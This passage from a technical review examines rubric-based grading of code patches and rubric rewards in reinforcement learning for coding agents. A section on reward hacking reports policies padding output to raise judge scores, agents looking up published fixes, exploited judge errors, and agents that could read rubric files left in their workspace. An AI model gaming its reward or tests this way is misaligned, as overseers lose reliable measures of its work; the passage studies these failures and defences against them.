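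If each rubric had contained every requirement, correctly weighted, and nothing else, regenerating it would have changed very little. The variation is therefore indirect evidence of omissions, invalid criteria or arbitrary weights, although it does not show which. The average AUROC was much steadier, between 0.818 and 0.842, so a new rubric can considerably change the verdict on a particular patch while barely changing the average.

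Averaging several rubrics, at about 25 cents each, would reduce these differences but would not add a requirement that the generator omits every time.

### django-14122: a real defect among bad deductions

The candidate patch for django-14122 described earlier, which wrongly dropped explicitly requested sort fields from the grouping of queries along with the default ones, scored 0.083. The rubric had ten criteria worth 24 points, and the patch earned only 2, for leaving existing tests alone. The other 22 points went as follows:

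| Unmet criteria | Points lost | Was the deduction fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sorting still affects grouping | 3 | Yes, and the tests miss this fault |
| Three criteria about the handling of default sort fields | 7 | No, the patch behaves as required (rating errors) |
| Two criteria that prescribe the reference patch's mechanism | 6 | No (over-specification) |
| Two criteria that confine the edits to one file or part of it | 5 | Doubtful, since the issue does not restrict the location |
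| A new test for the change | 1 | Doubtful, since the reference patch lost this point too |

With correct verdicts on the three criteria about default sorting, the patch would have scored 9/24, or 0.375. Also dropping the two criteria about the mechanism would have raised the score to 9/18, or 0.5. The rubric exposed a defect that the tests had missed, which is the best argument for using a rubric. But the defect accounts for only 3 of the 22 lost points, and anyone who saw just the total would have thought the patch nearly worthless.

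### django-16667: two different unstated demands

In django-16667, a date field in a web form crashes if a user submits a number too large for the program to handle. Django already had code for other invalid dates, which returned the user's input as text. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended that code to cover the new error. The reference patch instead returns the fixed text "0-0-0". The tests require that exact text, which the issue never mentions, and all fifteen systems failed.

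The rubric gave 1.0 to the nine patches that extended the existing code and changed nothing else. Four more scored 0.909 because they also edited other files. The reference patch scored only 0.773 because it failed two criteria that required the old kind of fallback text, which the issue does not require either. The generator's choice is easier to defend than the test's, since it follows what the code already did, but the narrow test and the rubric each required a particular answer to a question that the issue had left open.

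None of this affected the AUROC. A task that no system resolved has no pairs to compare.

### astropy-8707: a patch that cannot run

Resolving the issue in astropy-8707 requires making two methods in an astronomy library accept raw bytes as well as text. One candidate patch made this change but left a stray fragment of code, `**kwargs):`, in another file. The patch scored 0.943, even though Python cannot load a file with such a line and the benchmark therefore stopped with an error before running any tests.

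The fragment was visible in the diff, but no criterion covered whether the changed files were valid Python, and the judge marked every integrity and runtime criterion as met. The omission is understandable, since the prompt excludes generic items and "the code is valid Python" applies to every Python task. The simplest remedy is to leave this requirement out of the rubric and run a syntax checker on every patch before grading. This check doesn't need a working environment for the repository, but it would not catch a missing library or a call to a function that doesn't exist.

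### django-10914: the same change, different scores

The fix for django-10914, a task about permissions on uploaded files, is to change one default setting from `None` to `0o644`. Twelve systems made this change, some with extra edits to documentation or tests. Their scores ranged from 0.143 to 0.810. Even among the four patches with no other edits, three scored 0.762 and one scored 0.238.

Four of the nine criteria, such as whether uploads get the new permissions by default, depend only on the changed setting. For each patch, the judge marked all four as met or all four as unmet, apparently applying one reading of the change to all of them. These criteria are worth 11 of the rubric's 21 points, so a single misreading lowered a patch's score by 0.52. The usual estimate that one wrong verdict moves the score by about 0.05 assumes independent errors, but these errors occurred together.

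The reference patch scored 0.762, losing points only on three criteria that asked for changes to documentation and tests. Two of those criteria had a weight of 2, although the prompt allows no more than 1 for such items. Careful instructions reduce bad criteria only if the generator follows them, and a simple program could have checked the weights against this limit.

### Which disagreements are useful

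Four cases are too few to estimate how often a low score points to a real problem. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to estimate this for Agentic Rubrics on 100 tasks. They treated a score of 0.7 or more as acceptance and had GPT-5 label individual verdicts as useful or not. When the rubric and the tests agreed, GPT-5 labelled 78% of the verdicts useful, mostly because they concerned core behaviour, compatibility, the scope of the edits or edge cases.

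For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 54% of the unmet criteria useful. In those cases, the patch had most often missed the root cause or an important edge case. The remaining 46% included over-specified and redundant criteria, and some that contradicted the issue or the tests.

Both figures are uncertain because GPT-5 produced the labels. It was also the judge in this study, so it may have repeated its own misreadings when labelling. It was told to treat the issue, the reference patch and the tests as the correct specification. That makes it easy to spot a criterion that contradicts the accepted fix, but harder to recognise a valid requirement that the fix misses. The percentages also count verdicts rather than patches, so a patch with ten unmet criteria has ten times the influence of a patch with one.

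These labels concern validity only. GPT-5 saw the criteria that each rubric contained, and had no way to label one that was missing.

### Why agreement with tests cannot establish coverage

In the timeout example, the agent's patch and a complete patch would both pass the project's only new test, which checks downloads. The full rubric gives them 0.8 and 1.0. If the rubric's author deleted the criterion about both call sites, both patches would score 1.0. The rubric would then agree perfectly with the test, even though it covered less of the task. The prompt optimiser described above would also choose the shorter rubric.

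AUROC also fails to measure coverage, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a task has ten requirements and every failing patch leaves the original crash in place. A rubric with the single criterion "the crash no longer occurs" would have an AUROC of 1 and a coverage of 0.10. Real results suggest a similar problem. Gerek and colleagues compared three ways of setting the rubric's length on 44 tasks from the Sphinx documentation tool. The rubrics averaged 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria, and their AUROCs were 0.751, 0.754 and 0.754. The longest rubrics may have covered many more requirements or merely repeated themselves, and agreement with the tests does not show which.

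Scores on reference patches are no help either. A rubric with one trivial criterion would give every reference patch full marks.

Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure omissions. Doing so requires people who know the code to list the requirements from the issue and the repository before they see the rubric. If they see the rubric first, they can still judge its criteria, but they are likely to think in its terms and overlook requirements it omits. Someone then matches the experts' requirements to the rubric's criteria. Any requirement without a matching criterion is an omission. Unmatched criteria should go back to the experts, because each may be an over-specification or a valid point that they forgot.

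### Studies that measure omissions directly

The study closest to software patches is *DoGBench* (2026), which concerns changes to user documentation in code repositories. Maintainers and agents each wrote rubrics without seeing the other's. The agents' rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, missing about 22. The maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the agents' 361 criteria.

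Many of the unmatched criteria behind the second figure were valid. Of the 137 criteria absent from the maintainers' rubrics, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. When experts later read the generated rubrics, they often agreed with points they had not thought of themselves. An expert's list, too, therefore covers only some of the requirements. *DoGBench* had only one maintainer per repository, so it cannot show how much two maintainers' lists would have differed.

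*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much lower coverage on general prompts. The study used 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer. About 24% of the pairs answered coding questions. Two annotators wrote criteria from each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The researchers then compared the merged lists with rubrics from five automatic methods.

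| Study | Experts' criteria covered | Generated criteria that matched |
|---|---|---|
| DoGBench | 90.9% | 59.8% |
| RubricBench, range over five methods | 26.3–53.8% | 23.8–45.9% |

The two rows are not directly comparable. The DoGBench agents researched each task and worked from writing principles that experts had reviewed, while the RubricBench methods faced prompts that were often chosen for their difficulty. CheckEval, the RubricBench method with the highest coverage, also had some human help, since it started from general criteria that people had selected. Zhang and colleagues also used a strict matching rule, under which two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. A broad requirement that a generator splits into two narrower criteria could therefore count as missed. A model made the matching decisions and agreed with people on 79% of a sample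 of 200. *RubricRAG* (2026) instead counts a match when it is close enough to pass a set threshold, so its coverage depends on the threshold.

The omissions in RubricBench made judgments less accurate. Gemini 3 Flash identified the better response to a coding question 88.2% of the time with human rubrics, but only 59.0% of the time with rubrics it generated itself using one of the methods. A better judge would evidently not have solved the problem, since people judging a mixed sample of 100 pairs chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with generated ones. Generating more rubrics for each prompt left accuracy flat or slightly lower.

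One prompt asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB format in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required the response to say so and to define which queries it would support. The generated rubric omitted both requirements and instead required a particular library and design pattern that the user had not requested. It therefore favoured a partial converter that claimed to be complete over an honest answer with a limited scope. A rubric generator for software tasks could make the same mistake with an issue that asks for something impossible.

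No comparable figure exists for the Faros AI rubrics. Repository access should help a generator find requirements, as it seems to have done in DoGBench, but a code patch can break distant parts of a program in more ways than a page of documentation can.

### Looking for omissions without a full list

Experts' lists take time to write, and a faster approach is to start from known faults. Farrow, Li and colleagues (*When Rubrics Fail*, 2026) took model-written answers to medical questions and had another model, which had not seen the rubric, insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose. They then scored both versions. On the benchmark HealthBench, whose rubrics come from clinicians, the most common result was a tie, and the AUROC for these pairs was only 0.599. The original answer scored higher in most comparisons for only three of 13 types of error. Dosage errors were among the hardest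 to detect, although clinicians had strongly agreed that they could change a patient's treatment.

The same experiment would work for software. Yu and colleagues have produced subtly faulty versions of reference patches to strengthen tests, and an evaluator could check whether a rubric scores those versions lower than the originals. If the scores are tied, the rubric may lack a relevant criterion, or the judge may have overlooked the fault despite having one. Reading the rubric would usually show which. The experiment tests only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert.

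*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by having a model write a response designed to satisfy it. A reviewer lists what that response still lacks, and another step turns the valid gaps into new criteria. For a patch, this would mean writing a change that meets every criterion and asking what is still wrong with it. If the rubric in the timeout example lacked the call-site criterion, a reviewer might notice that uploads still ignored the setting. The prompt includes a warning that some gaps matter only for the approach the response took. Turning those into criteria would increase over-specification.

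Simply asking a model to inspect a rubric seems less promising. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, for example by deleting criteria or making them too rigid, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier did better on the damaged rubrics, at 75.0%, but it compared each one with its original version, which doesn't exist for a newly written rubric. Deleting criteria also left the average rating of the remaining ones largely unchanged, so a team that relied on such ratings could discard half of a rubric's requirements without noticing a loss of quality.

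## Rubric scores as a training reward

A gap in the rubric makes comparisons of finished patches less accurate. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the agent, because the score determines which behaviour the policy repeats. The reported gains from adding rubrics to test results are modest in experiments with coding agents. In experiments in other fields, some policies also learned to raise their scores without doing better work.

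### How a score changes the policy

Most of these projects use group-relative updates, as in the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄,

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and R̄ is the mean reward of the group. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes the policy slightly more likely to write what it wrote in that attempt. If it is negative, the policy becomes less likely to do so, and if it is zero, the attempt has no effect.

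Suppose four attempts at a hard issue all fail the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, every reward equals the average, so all four advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. A rubric might score the same attempts 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3, so the policy moves towards the first attempt and away from the last.

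Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example the standard deviation is 0.21, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. But scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 would give the same result, and those differences may be noise. In the tests by Gerek and colleagues, regrading alone moved scores by about as much. Some projects leave out the division.

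Adding the same amount to every score in a group changes none of the advantages, so the order of the attempts at one task matters most, as in best-of-K selection. Omitting a criterion can reverse that order. Suppose the rubric for the configurable timeout lacks the criterion about both call sites, which leaves 8 points. One attempt applies the setting only to downloads and documents it, so it scores 8/8. Another applies the setting to downloads and uploads but doesn't document it, so it scores 7/8. If these two attempts form a group, their advantages are about +0.06 and −0.06, and the policy learns to write documentation and overlook uploads. With the missing criterion restored, the scores are 0.8 and 0.9, and the advantages switch signs.

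Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Before the Rollout Ends* that unrelated errors partly cancel when an update averages over many tasks, so the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Averaging does not reduce an error that pushes the policy the same way on every task. A rubric generator that regularly omits second call sites is therefore worse for training than one that makes just as many unrelated mistakes.

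### Learning from attempts that fail

*SWE-TRACE*, a project at the phone maker vivo, combines a rubric for each issue with the test result. Each rubric covers which files and functions the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless checks, and whether it finishes within a reasonable number of steps. A separate model scores each attempt against the rubric. The researchers trained this model on pairs of attempts where only one passed the tests, or where a language model preferred one attempt's process.

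The paper's abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps. In training, however, the scoring model gives one score to the whole finished attempt, taking its steps into account. If s is that score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail, and

R = γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass,

where γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, for example, failing attempts earn at most 0.3 and passing ones at least 0.7, so no failure can outrank a pass. The rubric only orders attempts with the same test result.

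Starting from the same fine-tuned models, the researchers compared this reward with one that used only the tests. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model | Reward | Resolved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tests | 36.2% | 29,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | Tests and rubric | 38.9% | 26,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests and rubric | 63.5% | 27,600 |

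Both models improved, but the gains are small, at 12 to 14 tasks out of 500. The lower token use is less surprising, since one criterion rewards finishing within a step budget. No run used a generic rubric, so the comparison does not show whether the criteria had to be specific to each issue.

Scores for individual steps are used only after training, when the agent works on a new issue. The scoring model rates several possible next actions, and the agent carries out the highest-rated one. This raised the larger model's result from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel gave 69.9% and took 63.8 minutes per issue instead of 36.5. The rubric generator's inputs include the task's test suite, so if that suite is the designated tests, some of this gain is leakage.

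Yao and colleagues go further and reward attempts that the agent has not finished. They reason that a coding agent rarely abandons a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, so its early steps already provide some evidence of the outcome. They stop each attempt after 40 turns, and a judge scores it with a rubric written for that task. For django-14017, one criterion is whether the agent used each contradictory result to rule out a possible cause. For scikit-learn-14053, where the agent could not run the code, one criterion is whether it worked out a concrete constraint from the source or kept struggling with the installation.

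Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these rubrics by comparing earlier attempts whose test results it had. The researchers kept a revised rubric only if it agreed better with the tests, then searched for weights that improved the agreement further. They split SWE-bench Verified in three different ways, each time training Qwen 3.5 9B on 250 tasks and testing it on 200 others.

| Training method | Resolved, average of three splits |
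|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Complete attempts, rewarded by tests | 49.7% |
| The same, but learning only from the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| First 40 turns, rewarded by rubric | 51.6% |

The rubric's advantage of 1.9 points is small, and the researchers' margins of error do not cover differences between training runs. The rubric method more clearly saved tokens, using 52.7% fewer over the same number of training steps, not counting the earlier attempts and the work of writing rubrics. It also wasted fewer groups. With test rewards, 34.3% of groups had identical rewards and gave the policy nothing to learn from, even though the reward was the share of tests passed rather than pass or fail. With rubrics, the judge did not separate the attempts in 9.9% of groups.

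The rubrics often disagreed with the tests. Among 21,938 pairs of attempts with different test results, the rubric scored the attempt with the better test result higher in only 60.9%, counting ties as errors. Part of the disagreement may be because scoring required predicting work that the agent had not yet done. Policies trained on the two rewards still performed about equally well, perhaps because the rubric reward, though weaker, was available for more groups and many of its errors cancelled out.

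The rubrics drew on test results, so this does not show that rubrics can replace tests in projects that have none. In preliminary experiments, rubrics that a weaker model wrote without test results could not match test rewards.

Tied scores are another obstacle. Yao and colleagues had two newer models write rubrics in the manner of Agentic Rubrics for their own attempts, then select one attempt out of eight. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, 62.8% of the selected patches passed, compared with 58.6% for random choice. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 65.6% and 64.5%. At least two attempts shared the top score on 57.2% of Nemotron's tasks and 88.8% of Qwen's. During training, attempts with equal scores also get equal advantages, so a coarse rubric adds much less to the tests than intended. The team's own method, which writes criteria after comparing the attempts under way and continues only the promising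 ones, reached 67.6% for Nemotron and 71.4% for Qwen.

### Choosing among attempts that pass

Tests reward a careful fix and a sprawling one that happens to work equally. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to choose better examples for a model to imitate. At each step, the agent proposes three or five actions, and a judge rates them on four equally weighted criteria: following a recommended workflow, gaining information, planning sensibly and avoiding errors. The agent then carries out the best-rated action. The attempt becomes a training example only if its final patch passes the tests.

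The researchers fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 such examples. Before fine-tuning, it resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on examples selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%, while using the rubric raised it to 39.3% with three candidate actions per step and 42.6% with five. The model trained on the five-candidate examples also ran tests more often and made fewer avoidable errors, such as opening files that do not exist.

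In a second experiment, the model started at 48.0%, above the judge's 43%. Training on test-selected examples lowered its score to 46.8%, while using the rubric raised it to 50.6%. This suggests that a judge can help a model that is better at the task than the judge is. But the judge could see the reference patch, so some of the improvement may come from steering the agent towards the known fix rather than from the four criteria.

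Using a rubric this way makes the scores harder to game, because the judge selects the examples before fine-tuning begins. The model can still copy faults that the judge missed, but it cannot keep trying new outputs to raise its score.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, bring judgments of quality into reinforcement learning itself. Their method, Gagar, comes from Xiaomi and uses only groups that contain both passing and failing attempts. An agent acting as judge inspects the whole group together with the repository and can run checks of its own. It ranks the passing attempts on five criteria that are the same for every task:

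| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The approach suits the problem | 0.30 |
| The implementation is precise | 0.25 |
| The changes are no larger than necessary | 0.20 |
| There are no unintended side effects | 0.15 |
| The code is consistent with the project | 0.10 |

The rubric is generic, but comparing several solutions to one task helps the judge see which changes were unnecessary.

The ranking determines how much of its advantage each passing attempt keeps. Suppose two of four attempts pass, and each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the better pass keeps its full advantage and the other keeps half, the positive advantages become 0.5 and 0.25. They total 0.75 against −1.0 for the failures, so training would discourage the failures more than it encourages the passes. Gagar therefore scales both positive advantages up by the same factor, to 0.67 and 0.33, which restores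 their total to 1.0 and keeps the two-to-one ratio.

Without the rescaling, the average length of a training attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 training steps, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 with it. Results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, also became unstable without rescaling.

Trained with the full Gagar method, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash resolved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks after 28 steps, compared with 50.2% for a run that used only test rewards. That 12-point gap overstates Gagar's advantage, because the test-reward run had just dropped from 58.5% at step 20. Gagar's peak was 63.4%, about five points above that 58.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, the test-reward run levelled off at about 59%, while Gagar reached 62.5% with further training.

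Claude Opus 5 also rated the quality of the code on 30 tasks, without knowing which policy had written it. Gagar's attempts averaged 4.03 out of 5 and the others 3.70. Since the ratings used the same five criteria as the training, they mainly confirm that the policy learned what the judge had rewarded. They don't measure whether maintainers would accept more of its patches.

### How a policy gains score without gaining quality

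Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. *The Verification Horizon* argues that it is bound to happen if training against any fixed reward continues long enough. Developers cannot state everything they want, so every test suite, rubric or judge only approximates it. A policy that tries many solutions will find places where the approximation differs from the real aim, and training will reinforce what it finds.

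The Qwen Team's paper says a reward must be practical to use at scale, reflect what people want, and be hard to exploit. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what people want. Language-model judges can cover more of it at scale, but a policy can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Human experts reflect what people want and are hard to exploit, but they cannot grade millions of attempts. The paper concludes that developers have to keep revising the reward as the policy improves.

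Its example with rubrics is about training a policy to write web pages. One judge scored the source code and screenshots against a checklist. The policy trained with this judge learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer style and script code. Another judge scored recordings of a program clicking buttons and filling in forms on the page. Training with the second judge gave better results on held-out tasks, and the code stayed about the same length.

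Test rewards had a similar problem. Agents looked up the published fix, for instance. The Qwen Team added a monitor that penalised known shortcuts, and updated its list after each stage of training. On average across three benchmarks, solutions that used a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and solutions without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor produced these figures, so they do not account for shortcuts it did not recognise.

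These cases show that particular rewards failed, but they do not show that every fixed reward must fail, or how long a policy can train on a good rubric before learning to exploit it. A short training run might end before that happens.

The most detailed measurements come from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer written questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training.

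To find gains that came from judge errors, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore greatly reduced these false gains but did not eliminate them.

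The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The last column shows what each might look like for the timeout patch.

| Judge's error | Share | Possible equivalent in code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what a criterion requires | 36.0% | Sees the setting applied to downloads and marks "both call sites" as met |
| Assumes something that is not there | 34.6% | Supposes that code outside the diff handles uploads |
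| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Takes a limit on retries for a timeout |

Splitting the criterion about call sites in two, in line with the one-check rule in Agentic Rubrics, would make the first error less likely.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes cannot protect against gaps in the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model's answers before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. It found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

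The rubrics' weighting explains much of this. About 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the policy could gain points by adding material and lost few if the additions were wrong. The clinicians' rubrics in HealthBench also put most of their weight, 76.1%, on content that should be present, so the imbalance is not limited to rubrics written by models.

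A software rubric could encourage similar padding, such as needless error handling, extra documentation or a second fix "just in case", and the web-page experiment suggests that policies do learn to pad. Criteria against unnecessary changes, like those in Agentic Rubrics, offer some protection, and tests can catch additions that break something. However, nobody has measured how often policies trained with rubrics for repository patches exploit judge errors or missing criteria, and the medical percentages should not be used as an estimate.

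Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. At each checkpoint, they had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose as long as training was teaching the policy to meet the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising to the end. A coding team could use the same check to decide when to stop training, but it would not detect requirements missing from the rubric.

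### Two remedies: dropping criteria and attacking the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step and scores all attempts at a prompt on the rest. This makes the reward a less stable target, because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. The method adds no calls to the judge.

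The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's scores were:

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Best score in 600 steps | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
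| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline after the peak but did little to raise the best result. On the scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. A team with a reliable separate evaluation could get much of the same benefit by stopping training early.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. In the Matplotlib rubric described earlier, a patch failed four criteria because it misplaced an inset. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, all four are removed together in only one of 16 steps on average. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups. It further improved the scores given by the stronger judge in both domains and at every model size.

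Applying dropout to code has a drawback, because some software rubrics have only about ten criteria, and one or two of them may decide whether the patch works. If dropout removes the criterion about both call sites, the incomplete timeout patch can earn the highest reward in that step, although the criterion will count again in later steps. Dropout seems best suited to stock criteria that recur across prompts, such as "well organised", because one trick can satisfy them everywhere. Criteria that name a particular function are less open to such tricks. Dropout also cannot add a requirement that the rubric lacks.

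*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for requirements missing from a rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad response that still earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the response has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision kept the valid criteria. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, an error the first rubric does not check for. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

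The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. Grading with RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in a single pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. On the two sets about code, the gain over single-pass rubrics was only about three points. In one test, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

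Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It also led on every measure that corrected for length or formatting, which suggests that its policies were not simply writing longer answers. The team did not track reward hacking during training, so the evidence that RubricArmor reduces it is indirect.

Neither method has yet been used to train a coding agent. RubricArmor's approach may suit software well, because running the code can often confirm that a suspicious patch is defective, whereas in chat another model has to judge whether a response is bad. As with *Rubricon*, the rubric repairs could add overly specific criteria, so a coding version would need to test every revised rubric on several correct patches as well as the defective one.

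### Combining rubrics with tests

The software projects combine test results and rubric scores in different ways. Huang and colleagues count the rubric's choices only if the final patch passes the tests. The simplest version of this in reinforcement learning would give passing attempts their rubric score and failing ones zero. *SWE-TRACE* uses a weighted sum, and Gagar ranks the passing attempts.

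The table shows the advantages each method would give one group of four attempts, without division by the standard deviation. The weighted sum uses γ = 0.7, and the ranking gives the weaker pass half the weight of the stronger one.

| Attempt | Rubric score | Tests alone | Rubric alone | Gate | Weighted sum | Ranked passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passes | 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.44 | +0.67 |
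| B, passes | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.32 | +0.33 |
| C, fails | 0.8 | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| D, fails | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.50 |

Using the rubric alone moves the policy towards C, which fails the tests, and away from B, which passes them. That is right if the tests are unfair, but harmful if the rubric is unfair. The other methods all follow the test results in this group, so none of them will reinforce C, even if it is a correct patch that a narrow test rejected. It is better to remove such tasks before training. The Qwen Team had an agent filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and training on the rest gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

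The methods also differ in how they treat a pass with a low rubric score. Suppose three attempts pass with rubric scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and a fourth fails. Under the gate, the average reward is 0.5, so the third pass has an advantage of −0.3 and training makes the policy less likely to produce it. If its score is low only because the rubric describes a different design, training has discouraged a correct solution. A weighted sum can have the same effect when most of the group passes. As Dong and colleagues point out, Gagar's redistribution avoids this, because it can reduce a pass's positive advantage but not eliminate it.

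When every attempt fails, the gate and the ranking provide no signal, while the weighted sum still does. In *SWE-TRACE*, however, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the limit that γ seems to place on the rubric's influence. With γ = 0.7, four failures with rubric scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 get rewards of 0.27, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09. After the division, their advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as if the rubric were the only reward. The tests keep their priority only in groups where at least one attempt passes.

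No published experiment compares these methods on the same policy and tasks, so the choice depends mainly on how well the tests already distinguish between attempts. If most groups contain both passes and failures, ranking the passes by rubric score adds information about quality while limiting the damage from a faulty rubric. If most groups fail completely, the policy needs credit for partial progress, which a weighted sum can provide. It would then be safer to leave out the division and to check regularly, with a stronger judge or new tests, that the attempts with the highest rubric scores are closer to a solution.

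## Leakage between the known fix, the rubric and the policy

A high rubric score means little if the policy had access to the criteria in advance, or if the criteria only describe the fix that the developers chose. Both are forms of leakage, in which the rubric generator, the judge or the policy receives information that the evaluator should have withheld. The generator may copy the reference patch, the task text may state the criteria, or the generator or judge may have learned the fix in training. Benchmarks made from old issues are especially vulnerable because their fixes are already public.

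### Criteria copied from the known fix

A generator that reads the reference patch can easily turn the developers' choices into requirements. Suppose the developers of the configurable timeout wrote a helper function, `get_timeout`, and used it for both downloads and uploads. The generator might require that helper, and a patch that read the setting directly at both call sites would lose points even though it worked just as well. Google researchers gave their generator the accepted fix and found that its draft rubrics overfitted to that fix.

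A repository's version history may contain the patch, so withholding the patch alone is not enough. Raghavendra and colleagues block access to the history. Gerek and colleagues give the generator a fresh copy of the code with no history, and they also instruct it not to search branches or changelog entries for the fix. Removing the history is the stronger safeguard because it works even if the generator ignores the instruction. Internet access should be restricted too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that several recent coding agents scored much lower once they could no longer reach the version history or most of the internet.

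Gerek and colleagues set the target number of criteria from the length of the reference patch, but this target reveals little about the patch. Even if the generator knew the formula, it could infer from a target of nine only that the patch changes between 6 and 17 lines.

To test whether a rubric copies details of the reference patch, an evaluator needs correct patches that differ from it. If these patches fail criteria that the reference meets, someone who knows the code can decide whether the task requires those criteria.

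The judge can cause the same problem. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a design that gives the judge supporting material the policy doesn't see, such as a code repository or a reference solution. A repository would let the judge check facts outside the diff, but a reference solution might lead it to read "applies the timeout at both call sites" as "calls `get_timeout` at both call sites".

### A rubric within the agent's reach

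A policy might see the rubric in its prompt, in a file or in feedback on an earlier attempt. Files are easy to overlook. In Agentic Rubrics, the generator saves `rubrics.yaml` in the repository it explores. If an evaluator then started the policy in the same directory, it could read the rubric there and work through it. Starting each run from a clean copy of the repository prevents this.

Evaluators can legitimately use a rubric to give an agent feedback, but doing so changes what the score means. In preliminary trials, Gerek and colleagues sent unmet criteria back to the agent so that it could repair its patch. This raised the number of resolved tasks in some repositories and made no difference in others. The same rubric can no longer measure the repaired patch fairly, because the agent has seen part of it. The evaluator would need tests or criteria that the agent has not seen.

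A model can score much higher if it sees the rubric. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, put the rubric in the prompts of four small models and graded their answers with it. Scores rose by 43 to 46 percentage points on medical questions and by 31 to 35 on scientific ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, went from 33% to 78% on the medical questions without any training. The effect on coding agents may be smaller, since writing working code is harder than mentioning the points on a list.

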